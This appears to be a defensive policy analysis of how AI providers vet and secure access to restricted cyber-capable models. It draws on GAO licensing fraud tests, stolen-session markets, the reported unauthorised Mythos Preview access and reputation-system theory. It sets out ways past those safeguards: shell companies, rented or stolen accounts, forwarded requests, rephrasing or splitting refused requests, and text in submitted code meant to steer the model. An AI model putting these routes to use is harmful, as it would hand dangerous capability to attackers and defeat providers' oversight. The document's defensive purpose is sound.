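For the second test, described in GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016), the investigators rented three vacant premises but didn't furnish them. Officials visited all three and stopped two of the applications because the safety facilities were inadequate, according to NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*. At the third site, the official accepted assurances that the company would build its facilities, hire qualified staff and set up secure storage once it had the licence, as Exchange Monitor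 reported. He handed over the licence at the end of the visit. The investigators used it, and then an altered copy, to arrange two purchases that together reached a more dangerous category than either would alone.

White (2016) wrote on the NRC's blog that the state's procedure should have stopped this, but that its staff hadn't completed all the steps. The state revoked the licence, and regulators warned manufacturers and the other licensing states. In 2019, the NRC updated its guidance to require an in-person visit to every unknown applicant that includes questions about security.

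In the third test, the investigators set up five shell companies with websites and, instead of applying for licences, forged them from images they found online, according to NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. Two sellers shipped the material, which the investigators refused on delivery. A third order failed because someone recognised the licence as fraudulent. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) recommended that sellers confirm such licences with the regulator immediately.

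The NRC's staff drafted a rule to require this, but the commissioners split two to two in March 2024, and the agency dropped the rule, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2024). GAO still listed the recommendation as open in March 2026, nearly nineteen years after a supplier told its investigators about the gap.

Five applications are too few for a reliable success rate, but the pattern is fairly clear. The one application that nobody proposed to visit succeeded. Of the four that faced a visit, one succeeded, and only because the official accepted promises about the future as evidence. These results may also overstate how well visits work, because the investigators did not try to furnish the premises. A terrorist group with a bit more money could have bought shelves and hired a receptionist.

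AI providers have one big advantage over the NRC, which is that nobody can forge their final approval. Approval for Red Team Access, for example, is an account setting that Anthropic controls, not a piece of paper. Applicants could still forge the documents that support their application.

Visits would also reveal less about a cyber company. An empty room exposes a firm that claims to store radioactive material, but many honest penetration testers work from home on a laptop. An interview about past work would be a closer equivalent to a site visit. It should catch someone who only bought a shell company and a website, but a competent hacker might do well, since hackers and testers have much the same skills. Anthropic's published requirements mention neither a visit nor an interview.

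### What the accepted evidence is worth

For Red Team Access, Anthropic accepts several kinds of evidence from testing firms. For each one, a reviewer can ask whether the issuer can confirm it, how much it would cost to fake or buy, and whether it shows who controls the firm now or only what the firm did in the past. The costs below are rough judgements, not market prices.

| Evidence | Can the issuer confirm it? | Cost to fake or buy | Does it show present control? |
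| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Registration at least a year old | Yes, through the company register | A year's wait, or the price of an older company | No |
| Testing accreditation | Yes, through the accrediting body | High to earn, otherwise the price of an accredited firm | Only if the accrediting body checks again after a sale |
| CVE credit | Yes, but the name may be hard to tie to the applicant | One publishable software flaw | No |
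| Client reference | Only if the client can be identified and contacted | Low if an accomplice poses as the client | No, but it can show recent work |
| Staff certificates | Yes, through the certifying body | Training and exam fees, or a payment to someone who has passed | No, only that a person passed |

Accreditation is probably the strongest evidence, because an outside body has examined the firm and can be asked about it by name. It is also the evidence a good small firm is least likely to have, so Anthropic offers small firms another route.

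Client references are the weakest evidence. Anthropic lets applicants redact them, reasonably, because a report on a bank's security flaws shouldn't circulate. But if the applicant redacts the client's name, the reviewer has nobody to call. If the name is visible, the client could be a second shell company with the same owner. Douceur's result about vouching applies here, since requiring one reference doesn't stop someone who controls two companies. A reviewer can do better by choosing a well-known client and finding its phone number independently.

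A CVE credit used to be good evidence that someone at the firm had uncommon skill. It is probably weaker evidence each month, because AI models now find flaws in bulk, as they did for Glasswing's partners. An attacker might honestly earn a credit using a generally available model, and it would be little evidence of what he planned to do with Mythos.

Anthropic accepts a page on the applicant's own website as public information about a small firm's services. GAO's last five shell companies also had websites. The page gives a reviewer claims to check, but it shouldn't count for much by itself.

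### A new shell, a dormant company and a real firm

GAO's companies in the first test were about four months old when they applied for licences. At that age, they would have failed Anthropic's one-year minimum for small testing firms, but not the published requirements for Defense Access, which have no minimum age. An attacker who wants Red Team Access for a new shell company has to wait until it is a year old and find two certified testers and some evidence of a client.

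How much this costs him depends on how carefully the reviewer looks. If he employs two testers at $100,000 a year each, the front costs at least $200,000 in wages, though it could earn some of that back from real clients. If he can instead pay two certificate holders $5,000 each to use their names, the cost falls to about $10,000 plus fees. A short video call with each tester, arranged through contact details from the certifying body, could therefore raise the cost twentyfold, though it wouldn't catch testers who were willing to lie on camera.

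Someone who buys a dormant company meets the age requirement immediately, because the company's registration date is genuine but predates the purchase. The obvious remedy is to count the company's age from the last change of directors or owners. This works well for directors where the register publishes changes, but for owners it depends on the patchy registers described above or on the applicant's honesty. It would also delay some honest firms that had just been sold or restructured.

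An attacker would do better to buy a working testing firm than a dormant one, because a working firm has accreditations, clients and certified staff that the provider can confirm. The price would deter most criminals but perhaps not an intelligence service. A firm can also be sold the week after it is approved, so the provider has to ask about ownership again from time to time.

None of these checks helps against a malicious employee at a real firm, because the firm's registration is old, its accreditation is current, its clients exist, and its owners are who they claim to be. The attacker's main obstacle may be getting through a job interview, as the North Korean workers did. After approval, protection depends on the provider's limits and monitoring, and on the firm's own supervision. An established firm has more reason to supervise its staff than the owner of a $1,000 shell company, because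 it could lose its clients and accreditation, while the shell's owner can register another company.

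## Stolen, rented and shared accounts

A provider approves a person or an organisation but attaches the approval to an account. Anyone who can send requests from that account gets the looser safeguards, so an attacker who steals or borrows an approved account never has to show a passport or a company registration.

### What the provider can see

Suppose Dana, a penetration tester, has a seat in Anthropic's Red Team Access through her firm.

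A thief could steal Dana's login session. When she signs in, the server gives her browser a session token, a string of characters that the browser attaches to every later request so that she doesn't have to sign in again. Anyone who copies the token can send requests as Dana without her password or security key. The provider might notice that the device is unfamiliar or that she seems to have moved from Leeds to Toronto in ten minutes. But thieves can hide both signs with special browsers and proxy connections, according to Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in*.

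Dana may also notice the theft herself, from strange conversations in her history or a large bill. One seller of accounts for an AI video service told Okta that a new account was better than a hacked one, because hacked accounts were more likely to be shut down. The seller had a history of cheating customers, but the reasoning is sound.

If Dana rents out her account, nobody reports it, and she can answer any login prompt and repeat any selfie check for the renter. If he connects from his own computer, the login comes from a new device in a new place, but she can explain that she bought a laptop and is on holiday. If he uses remote access software on her machine, as the North Korean workers did, the device and IP address look normal.

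Dana could also misuse her seat on her own. The right person would be using the right laptop, so only her requests could reveal the misuse. Her job is to attack systems with permission, and a request to attack one without permission can look the same. Her employer knows which clients have hired the firm, so it has a better chance of catching her than Anthropic does.

Finally, her firm could act as a small transfer station, forwarding outsiders' requests through its one very valuable account. Anthropic would see requests from the firm's usual servers. The volume might rise, and the requests might concern dozens of unrelated targets, but an honest testing firm with forty clients would produce similar traffic.

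### The trade in stolen sessions

Most stolen sessions come from infostealers, malware that copies passwords, session tokens and other secrets from a victim's computer. Criminals sell the stolen data in bundles called logs, and give some away to attract subscribers. Okta analysed one free batch, posted on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026, with data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. One victim had downloaded a pirated strategy game that contained an infostealer, and the thieves got his ChatGPT session.

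These are the four services with the most login tokens in Okta's main count:

| Service | Login tokens | Not yet expired | Machines affected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 (29%) | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 (73%) | 245 |

A separate search found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, mostly from OpenAI. Okta also found 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI and two other services. These keys let software use a model without anyone signing in.

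Okta found AI-related tokens on most of the infected machines, but only because it counted Google logins, which open Gmail as well as Gemini. Claude sessions were on about 7% of the machines. Okta doesn't report testing the unexpired tokens, and some may no longer have worked, since a provider or employer can cancel a session early. The sample was free, though, and paying customers may get fresher tokens. Okta sells the kind of session monitoring it recommends against this theft, so it benefits if the problem looks large.

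Other researchers have found similar thefts from companies' cloud accounts, a practice they call LLMjacking. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with the security firm Mandiant, draws on investigations of break-ins. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that fraudulent charges in some cases passed $100,000 in one day. Mandiant, which Google owns, also sells help with such incidents, but victims' bills are harder to exaggerate than forum advertisements.

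Some thefts are easy for any provider to spot. Business Standard (2026) reported that in a May 2026 case investigated by the security firm CrowdStrike, the attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in the first two minutes. A thief who used Dana's account to ask for one exploit during normal working hours would be much harder to spot.

The attacker in that case started with a stolen cloud key that didn't give him access to the models. He gave himself more permissions and then completed the cloud company's requirements for model access. He couldn't have approved himself for a verified tier this way, because for most linked cloud accounts an administrator has to turn on the tier in Anthropic's own portal. But a thief with the right cloud permissions might be able to use a tier that an administrator had already turned on.

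Some thieves want the access for hacking. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Bitsight found stolen AI keys powering an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums. Stolen access also makes the hacker harder to find, because the activity is first traced to the victim (Kirk, 2026, *Inside the underground market for AI access*).

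There is less evidence about rented accounts. Analysts at the security firm Flare studied hundreds of posts in fraud-oriented communities and found repeated offers of discounted AI subscriptions and bundles of several tools, according to a copy of their analysis on Fixed Intel. An advertisement doesn't prove that the account works, or show whether it was stolen, rented out by its owner or never had a real owner.

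None of this research identifies a stolen or rented account in a verified cyber tier. Accounts in these tiers are rare, but a buyer can search many logs. If one in a thousand of the Claude users in Okta's batch had Defense Access, we would expect about 0.4 of their machines in that batch and about 40 in a hundred similar batches. Criminals already have software that sorts logs by AI service and checks which tokens still work.

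### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

The closest known case involving a restricted model began with a contractor. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model meant only for Project Glasswing's members, since the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, and SiliconANGLE (2026) added that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the claim.

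*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account of how a group of users guessed where Anthropic's Mythos model was. One member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, and the group combined that access with information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup.

Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). People familiar with the matter told Techopedia that the access seemed to involve an external development platform, not the systems that serve Anthropic's customers, and that they knew of no evidence of it spreading further. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

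If the reports are right, Anthropic's choice of customers didn't keep the group out, because nobody in it had to pose as a customer. Limits on customers' seats and devices wouldn't have helped either, unless Anthropic applied them to its contractors too. The group reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story. It reportedly hadn't used the model for cybersecurity work, so monitoring for cyber misuse would have had little to flag.

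David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak was "bound to happen", since thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access. He also said China must already have breached the model, but that was a guess.

### Which route each defence closes

Anthropic and OpenAI use several defences against borrowed accounts, and most of them work best against theft.

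| Defence | Stolen session or key | Rented account | Employee misuse | Forwarded requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware passkey | Stops remote login, but not use of a copied session | Holder can lend the key | No effect | No effect |
| Short-lived credentials | Cut the time a thief has | Holder can renew them | No effect | No effect |
| Approved network addresses | Block use from elsewhere | Renter must go through the holder's network | No effect on site | No effect if sent from the firm's servers |
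| Managed devices | Make infection less likely | Employer may spot remote access software | Employer may have a record | Little effect |
| Seat caps | Fewer people to steal from | Fewer possible sellers | Fewer employees with access | One seat can serve many outsiders |
| Bans on passing access on | No effect | Penalty if caught | No effect if the employee acts alone | Penalty if caught |

### Passkeys, sessions and API keys

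A passkey replaces a password with a pair of cryptographic keys. The website sends a random challenge, the user's device signs it with a private key, and the website checks the signature. The browser ties the signature to the site's real address, so a fake login page can't reuse it. With a hardware-backed passkey, the private key stays inside the device, so a remote thief can't copy it.

From 1 June 2026, individuals using OpenAI's most capable cyber models had to turn on a setting that replaces passwords with passkeys or security keys, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026). Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported that they also needed a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September. OpenAI's current help page gives existing individual users until 1 October. Anyone who doesn't comply returns to the standard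 level of access.

Instead of following the rule, organisations can attest that their staff sign in with a phishing-resistant method, according to OpenAI's April announcement. Yubico (2026), which sells a discounted pair of keys to OpenAI's users, wrongly announced that the rule covered all members of the programme.

For individuals, OpenAI doesn't count a passkey stored on a phone, computer or password manager as hardware-backed. It requires the physical key to provide signed information about its model, which makes a software imitation harder to register. The security setting also disables account recovery by email or text message, and support staff can't restore access, so a thief can't get into the account by taking over Dana's phone number or persuading a support agent. However, a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good.

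A thief may still be able to get in without the physical key. OpenAI requires a second sign-in method, which can be an ordinary passkey that syncs between devices, so the thief could break into the syncing service instead. Account holders who willingly share access are even harder to stop. Users can register a spare physical key, so someone renting out an account could mail one key to the renter and keep the other.

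A passkey also protects only the login, so it doesn't stop someone from using a session token stolen afterward. OpenAI shortens sessions and alerts users to new logins, but using a stolen token may not trigger an alert because it doesn't require a new login. A newer technique, Device-Bound Session Credentials, ties the session to one device so that a copied token is useless elsewhere. Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, supports it, but websites must also add support. Neither company lists the technique among its published requirements for verified users.

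API keys have a similar weakness, because a fixed key works for anyone who has it until somebody cancels it. Anthropic currently requires organisations with Defense Access to use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and to replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, the second proof will have to resist phishing, and Anthropic will ban static or long-lived API keys. Organisations in the two upper tiers that use Anthropic's own developer console already have to turn API keys off.

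Anthropic recommends a replacement called Workload Identity Federation. A program proves what it is through its company's identity system and receives a credential that soon expires. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment has three and a half days left on average, while a one-hour credential has thirty minutes. Logs can take weeks to reach a buyer, so even a seven-day limit would make most of the keys in them useless. It would do little against a thief who uses the key the same afternoon. Someone who controls the machine that requests the credentials can also request new ones.

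### Networks, devices and seats

OpenAI accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest cyber model, only from network addresses on an approved list. Okta notes that a thief can't replay a valid session from an address outside such a list. The thief would have to send requests through the victim's network, which takes more skill and gives the victim's security team another chance to notice. The rule suits a company with a fixed office connection, but it would be a nuisance for an independent researcher who works from home and at conferences.

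Anthropic's Red Team Access requires devices that the organisation controls, accounts on the company's domain, background checks and limits on outgoing network traffic. Specialized Access adds managed devices with malware protection. An employer that controls Dana's laptop can stop her from installing a pirated game, or the remote access software that someone renting her account would need. Defense Access requires none of this, so an approved researcher might use the laptop his children play games on.

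Applicants attest to these measures, and Anthropic's published rules don't describe an inspection. A careless firm could wrongly believe it complies, and a dishonest one could lie, though it would risk losing access. Anthropic's console does enforce the ban on API keys, by keeping a workspace inactive until it meets that requirement.

Seat caps reduce the number of people who could leak access. Suppose each approved person has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of an account or lending it out, independently of everyone else. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 2.5% with 25 people, 7% with 75, and 98% with 4,000, roughly the number of people Lindner had in mind for Mythos Preview. But the caps apply to each organisation. A hundred firms with 75 seats each have 7,500 people, so at the same rate at least one leak across the programme is almost certain, although the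 caps do make it easier for each firm's managers to know whom to watch.

Anthropic counts every administrator as a seat, so a firm can't give extra people access by calling them administrators. It also tells organisations that use outside testers to have the testing firm apply separately, so contractors shouldn't need to borrow a client's seats. Several people could still share one login under these rules.

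### Finished results and direct access

All these controls are meant to keep the wrong person out of the account. Anthropic can also limit what a person gets once inside by giving him finished results instead of letting him direct the model.

A user with direct access writes the instructions and reads the replies. If the model refuses, the user can rephrase the request, split it into harmless-looking steps, or use one answer to improve the next question. To prevent this, Anthropic is working with partners on security products that run Mythos in the background for one task, such as fixing flaws. The customer receives only a list of suggested patches and cannot ask the model for an exploit.

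Anthropic accepts applications for managed services, whose staff review Claude's work before giving it to customers, and for what it calls constrained products. Customers use constrained products for defensive work but can't direct the model or see its raw output. These products are limited to the Defense level, and Anthropic must be able to retain the data.

Someone who steals a customer's login to a managed service can order a security test, but he has to get the request past the firm's staff. A constrained product has no human reviewer, but he can get only what the product provides. Passkeys and device rules make it harder for an attacker to get in, and delivering finished results reduces V, the extra capability he gains once inside.

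V doesn't fall to zero, because a list of patches also reveals the flaws they fix. Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, uses Mythos 5 to examine a customer's code and returns each flaw with a severity rating and a suggested fix. Anthropic says the product scans code the customer owns, but hospitals and banks run a lot of open-source software that anyone can copy. A thief with a borrowed login might submit some of it and learn about a flaw before its maintainers do. The thief would still have to write the exploit or find another model willing to help.

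The submitted code could also contain text meant to steer the model away from its task. Anthropic says it and its partners have measures to check that the model stays within scope, but it doesn't describe those measures.

Restricting output also has a downside for honest users. Dana's job is to show that an attacker could get in, and a list of patches doesn't show that. Anthropic can give most defenders finished results, but penetration testers will still need direct access, and their accounts are the most valuable to steal.

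## Trust scores computed from other users' ratings

An AI provider can inspect documents and devices because every applicant has to go through it. The file-sharing networks of the early 2000s had nobody in that position. Their members, known as peers, copied music and software from each other's computers under made-up names, and malicious peers answered requests with decoys or viruses. Each peer knew how its own downloads had turned out, so researchers tried to combine those experiences into a score for every peer. But attackers can submit ratings too, and can open extra accounts to submit more.

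### How EigenTrust works

*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) starts with each peer's own experience. Peer i's local rating of peer j, sᵢⱼ, is the number of satisfactory downloads i has had from j minus the number of unsatisfactory ones.

If peers passed these totals on directly, an attacker could claim a million good downloads from an accomplice. EigenTrust therefore converts each peer's ratings into shares that add up to 1, with negative ratings counting as zero:

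cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σⱼ max(sᵢⱼ, 0)

Suppose Ann's balance is +6 with Bob, +2 with Carol and −5 with Dave. She gives 0.75 of her trust to Bob, 0.25 to Carol and none to Dave. An attacker's shares also add up to 1, however many downloads he invents. The conversion loses information, because Dave gets the same zero as a stranger and the shares don't show whether Bob is excellent or merely better than Carol.

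Ann can now ask the peers she trusts about peers she has never met, and weight each answer by her trust in whoever gives it. Her indirect trust in peer k is the sum of cᵢⱼcⱼₖ over every peer j she asks. She can then ask their friends, and the friends of those friends. If C is the table of all the shares, then under mild conditions everyone who keeps asking ends up with the same list of scores, t, which satisfies t = Cᵀt, where Cᵀ is C with rows and columns swapped. Each peer's score is therefore the sum of the trust shares it receives, each weighted by the score of the peer who gives it.

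A group of attackers who trust only each other can exploit this, because trust that flows into the group never flows out. Kamvar and colleagues deal with that by choosing a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and sending part of everyone's trust back to them at each step:

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here p divides one unit of trust among the pre-trusted peers, and a is a number between 0 and 1. The computer starts with t = p and applies the right-hand side repeatedly until the scores settle, which took fewer than ten rounds in a simulated network of 1,000 peers. A peer that trusts nobody counts as trusting the pre-trusted peers.

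A peer's score is the fraction of time that someone moving randomly through the network would spend at that peer. At each step, they return to a pre-trusted peer with probability a. Otherwise, they move to a peer that the current one trusts, chosen in proportion to the current peer's trust shares.

### A network of four users

Take one pre-trusted user, P, one honest user, G, and two attackers, M1 and M2. P has mostly had good experiences with G but has also been taken in by M1, so it gives 0.9 of its trust to G and 0.1 to M1. G trusts only P. The attackers trust only each other. With a = 0.2, the scores satisfy:

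- P = 0.2 + 0.8G
- G = 0.8 × 0.9P
- M1 = 0.8 × (0.1P + M2)
- M2 = 0.8M1

In the solution, P has 47.2% of all trust, G 34.0%, M1 10.5% and M2 8.4%. The two attackers together hold about 19%, although P gave them only a tenth of its trust. Once the wanderer reaches M1, he moves back and forth between the attackers for five steps on average (1/a) before returning to P, and every step adds to their scores.

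With a = 0 he never returns. Each round trip from P to G and back moves a tenth of the honest users' remaining trust to the attackers. The honest pair have 35% left after ten trips and about 0.5% after fifty, and in the end the attackers have everything. If we keep a = 0.2 and remove P's endorsement of M1, the attackers get nothing, however they rate each other.

Adding a thousand more fakes to the ring wouldn't raise the attackers' 19%, because they would all share the same small amount of trust from P. But fakes can change how much of that trust one account gets. M1 would score only 4.4% without M2, but adding that one fake partner raises its score to 10.5%. That would be enough to get M1 into a service that admitted everyone above 10%.

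Raising a shrinks the attackers' share, to about 6% at a = 0.5, but it also lowers the scores of honest users several introductions away from P. After three steps, trust keeps 51% of its strength at a = 0.2 and only 12.5% at a = 0.5. Kamvar and colleagues don't report which value they used in their simulations.

No value of a helps if a pre-trusted user is malicious. Suppose there are three pre-trusted users with equal weight, and one trusts only its accomplices. That user and its accomplices then hold at least a third of all trust at any a above zero, because they receive a third of the trust that flows back to the pre-trusted users and pass none of it to anyone else. Kamvar and colleagues recommend choosing very few pre-trusted peers for this reason, but leave how to choose them to others.

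### The simulated attacks

Most of the simulations had about 60 honest peers, three of them pre-trusted, and a varying number of attackers. The attackers connected to the ten best-connected peers so that they would see as many requests as possible. Honest peers also passed on a bad file 5% of the time by mistake. When several peers offered a file, the downloader picked one at random in proportion to its score, with a 10% chance reserved for peers who had no score yet. (Always picking the highest score made one peer the source of nearly everything it could supply.)

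| Model | What the attackers do | Result with EigenTrust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Always send bad files, and rate up other attackers they happen to meet | About 10% of downloads are bad |
| B | Always send bad files, and trust each other in a ring from the start | About 10% are bad, against 87% without EigenTrust, when 40% of peers are malicious |
| C | Form the same ring but send good files some of the time | Up to 28% are bad |
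| D | Split up: some send only good files and give all their trust to the rest, who send only bad ones | About 5,000 bad downloads for 400–500 good files supplied |

The defense worked against models A and B. Because of the pre-trusted peers, the ring in model B made almost no difference, though it would otherwise have greatly raised the attackers' scores. Honest mistakes caused much of the remaining 10%.

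In model C, 20 attackers among 73 peers earned some real trust from honest peers by sending some good files. They did the most damage when half their files were good. Kamvar and colleagues argue that this strategy gains attackers too little for the good files they must supply. In one case, attackers who sent good files 30% of the time had to supply 1,850 of them to spread 5,000 bad ones. Beyond about 20%, each increase in the share of good files required more extra good files than it produced in extra bad downloads. An attacker who sends mostly bad files also ends up with a negative balance of ratings, which counts as zero.

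That protection stops once more than half of a peer's files are good. A peer whose files are good 60% of the time gains 20 points for every 100 downloads. After 1,000 downloads by the same person, it has +200, more than an honest peer with 150 good files and no bad ones. Subtracting bad downloads from good ones rewards volume, so a peer that often provides bad files can outrank a reliable peer with fewer downloads.

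Model D is worse for the defender because no attacker has to behave inconsistently. The "spies" send good files, so their records stay clean, and they use the trust they earn to promote their accomplices. By sending about 500 good files, attackers caused roughly 5,000 bad downloads in model D, compared with 2,500 using camouflage in model C. The model D attackers still did less damage than they would have without EigenTrust.

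EigenTrust is vulnerable to the spies because it is designed on the assumption that a peer that supplies good files also rates other peers honestly. It uses one score for both, so supplying good files gives a peer more influence over everyone else's score. In *New Metrics for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Donato, Paniccia and colleagues try to separate the two by looking at whom a peer endorses. In model D, neither the spies nor their accomplices ever endorse an honest peer, so we can detect them by following endorsements backwards from the honest peers and seeing who is never reached. The attackers can evade this test by endorsing a few honest peers, a response that Donato and colleagues include among their new attack models.

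The original paper describes two more attacks but does not simulate them. In model E, one person floods the network with new identities and drops each after it sends one bad file. These identities get most of the 10% of traffic reserved for newcomers, so honest newcomers rarely get a chance to prove themselves. Kamvar and colleagues propose making it harder to join, for example by requiring newcomers to solve a puzzle that only a human can solve.

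In model F, a peer sends one virus in every hundred files. "The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks" acknowledges that EigenTrust doesn't address this attack. Ratings are calculated by subtracting bad files from good ones, so the peer scores +98 after a hundred files, when a perfect record would score +100. Most file-sharers in 2003 were downloading songs and could tolerate this weakness. But someone who wants an exploit for a hospital's web server needs only one, and can use the same strategy by asking an AI model 99 ordinary questions first.

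### Why treating everyone alike doesn't work

Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of scoring rules can't prevent users from gaining as M1 does, by inventing a friend. Loiseau (2016) explains the result in *Network Economics*, a set of university lecture slides.

A reputation function takes a map of how much each user trusts the others and returns a score for each user. It is symmetric if swapping two users' names in the map just swaps their scores, so that a score depends only on a user's position in the map. PageRank, the formula Google introduced for ranking web pages, is symmetric. EigenTrust uses nearly the same formula but isn't symmetric, because it gives the pre-trusted peers a special role.

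There are two standards for resisting fakes. A function is value-Sybilproof if nobody can use fake accounts to get a higher score than he had before, for himself or for any of the fakes. It is rank-Sybilproof if nobody can use them to draw level with or overtake someone who ranked above him. Cheng and Friedman's theorem is that no symmetric function is rank-Sybilproof, even against an attacker who may add only one account. (The theorem leaves aside trivial functions, such as one that gives everybody the same score.)

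An attacker with unlimited accounts can game any symmetric trust function. He makes a fake copy of every user in the network and has the copies rate each other exactly as the originals do. The network then consists of two identical halves, so a symmetric function has to give the attacker's copy of the top-ranked user the same score as the original.

Breaking the tie between the halves requires trusting somebody in advance. The max-flow function does this by scoring a user by how much trust can flow to him from a chosen starting user, treating each trust link as a pipe of limited width. Max-flow is value-Sybilproof, meaning that an attacker can't raise his score by creating fake accounts, because all the trust that reaches him still has to come through the links that real people gave him.

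This method isn't rank-Sybilproof, because an attacker can also raise his rank by lowering others' scores. Suppose he gets 5 units of trust directly from the starting user, while an honest rival gets 3 directly and 4 through him, for a total of 7. If he moves his endorsement from her to a fake account that nobody else trusts, her score drops to 3, below his 5.

PathRank meets both standards. It scores each person using only the best path from the starting user. If someone ranks above the attacker, her best path can't run through him, because she would then be further away than he is, so he can't cut it. The drawback is that PathRank ignores almost everything people report, so a hundred moderately good endorsements count for no more than the best of them.

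Choosing a starting point is necessary but not sufficient. EigenTrust has one, and M1 still more than doubled his score. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, trace this trick to the way PageRank counts repeat visits. Two accounts that link only to each other keep the wanderer moving between them, which can often multiply a PageRank score by three or four. Hopcroft and Sheldon instead score a user by the probability that the wanderer reaches him before returning to the start. Repeat visits don't raise this score, so M1 would score 0.19 with or without M2.

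Their method also limits how much an attacker can promote other users. He can't raise anyone's score by more than his own score, and his total influence over everyone's scores is at most his own score divided by the probability that the random walk restarts at each step. If every walk starts from a fixed set of trusted users, extra accounts don't help him raise his own score.

Hopcroft and Sheldon consider Cheng and Friedman's standard very strong because it forbids even the smallest improvement in rank, and they would rather limit the damage. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* similarly presents a protocol that limits the harm from each malicious user and keeps the worst-case loss per honest user from growing with the size of the community. Limiting harm is a sensible goal where people deal with each other often and can absorb some losses, but it is less reassuring where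 even one bad interaction is unacceptable.

### When trust runs out

In some reputation systems, members earn priority by doing work for others and lose it by receiving work. Under PageRank, by contrast, a website keeps its score when people visit it. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, show that fake accounts are more dangerous in the first kind of system, because each fake can receive work without reducing its owner's priority.

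They proved an impossibility result for any accounting mechanism that meets four conditions:

- Adding someone with no connections doesn't change anyone else's score.
- Scores don't depend on names. (Seuken and Parkes call this symmetry, but it is a different condition from Cheng and Friedman's, because each member still judges the others from its own position.)
- At least sometimes, one positive report from a known member can raise a stranger's score above the default.
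- Nobody can improve his own score or lower a rival's by misreporting the work he did or received.

They concluded that every such mechanism is open to a "strongly beneficial" Sybil attack, in which the attacker can gain an unlimited amount relative to what he puts in. Suppose Ben does ten hours of work for Ann, so she believes his reports. He then tells her that a stranger has done ten hours of work for him. The stranger is one of Ben's fake accounts, but Ann can't tell, and she works for it. When that account's score is used up, Ben creates another.

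In *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (2021), Stannat, Ileri and colleagues found a gap in the proof. Seuken and Parkes had not counted the ten hours of real work that Ben had to do before the attack. Once those hours are included, Ben only breaks even if a single fake account gets ten hours of work from Ann. Stannat and colleagues report that Seuken and Parkes agreed.

The impossibility returns if we also assume that introducing another stranger doesn't lower the scores of those Ben has already introduced, which is true of several existing mechanisms. A hundred fakes could then collect 1,000 hours in return for his ten. Stannat and colleagues also prove that the reputation Ben can gain from any number of fakes stays within a fixed multiple of what he earned honestly if all the strangers he introduces can't get more between them than one would have got alone, and if similar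 limits apply to chains of introductions and to multiple routes between users.

Seuken and Parkes had already repaired their argument in *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (2014). There they count the initial work and consider how many newcomers one member can introduce. If there is no limit, the strong attack always works. They also built a mechanism in which each introduction uses up some of Ann's trust in Ben's recommendations. After enough introductions, she stops working for people he recommends and the strong attack fails, though Ben can still make a limited profit.

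They could remove even that profit by subtracting each hour a newcomer receives from Ben's own score. But then honest members would have a reason not to report newcomers' good work, because a truthful report would lower their own priority. Seuken and Parkes show that, under their assumptions, no mechanism can let members introduce newcomers, keep honest reporting in members' interest, and rule out every profitable fake.

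### Endorsements in AI access

Customers of an AI provider don't rate each other, so there is no table C from which to compute their scores. They do provide endorsements, such as the accreditations, client references and employer attestations in Red Team Access. Anthropic approves or refuses an application instead of computing a score, so the percentages above don't apply. But as in the four-user example, an attacker's success depends on whether somebody the provider trusts endorses them and how much weight the rules give that endorsement.

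The provider's first trusted parties correspond to P. For a cyber tier, they include company registries, accrediting bodies, certificate issuers and everyone with authority to publish CVE records. The list is longer than it looks, and the provider doesn't control who is on it. An attacker could also create a rough equivalent of Cheng and Friedman's copied network by inventing several testing firms, the clients they test, and a professional association that accredits them, all with consistent paperwork. The provider can stop this attack only by requiring the chain of endorsements to end at a body it chose in advance, and the attack still succeeds if that body is corrupt or careless.

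EigenTrust also makes endorsers divide a fixed amount of trust, which real endorsements don't. P has one unit, so whatever it gives M1 it can't give G. An accrediting body can issue any number of certificates, and the thousandth is worth as much to its holder as the first. An employer's attestations work the same way up to the seat cap. Automatic approval on Anthropic's Team plan comes close to the unlimited introductions that Seuken and Parkes found impossible to defend, although a ban on passing access on at least keeps the chain of introductions short.

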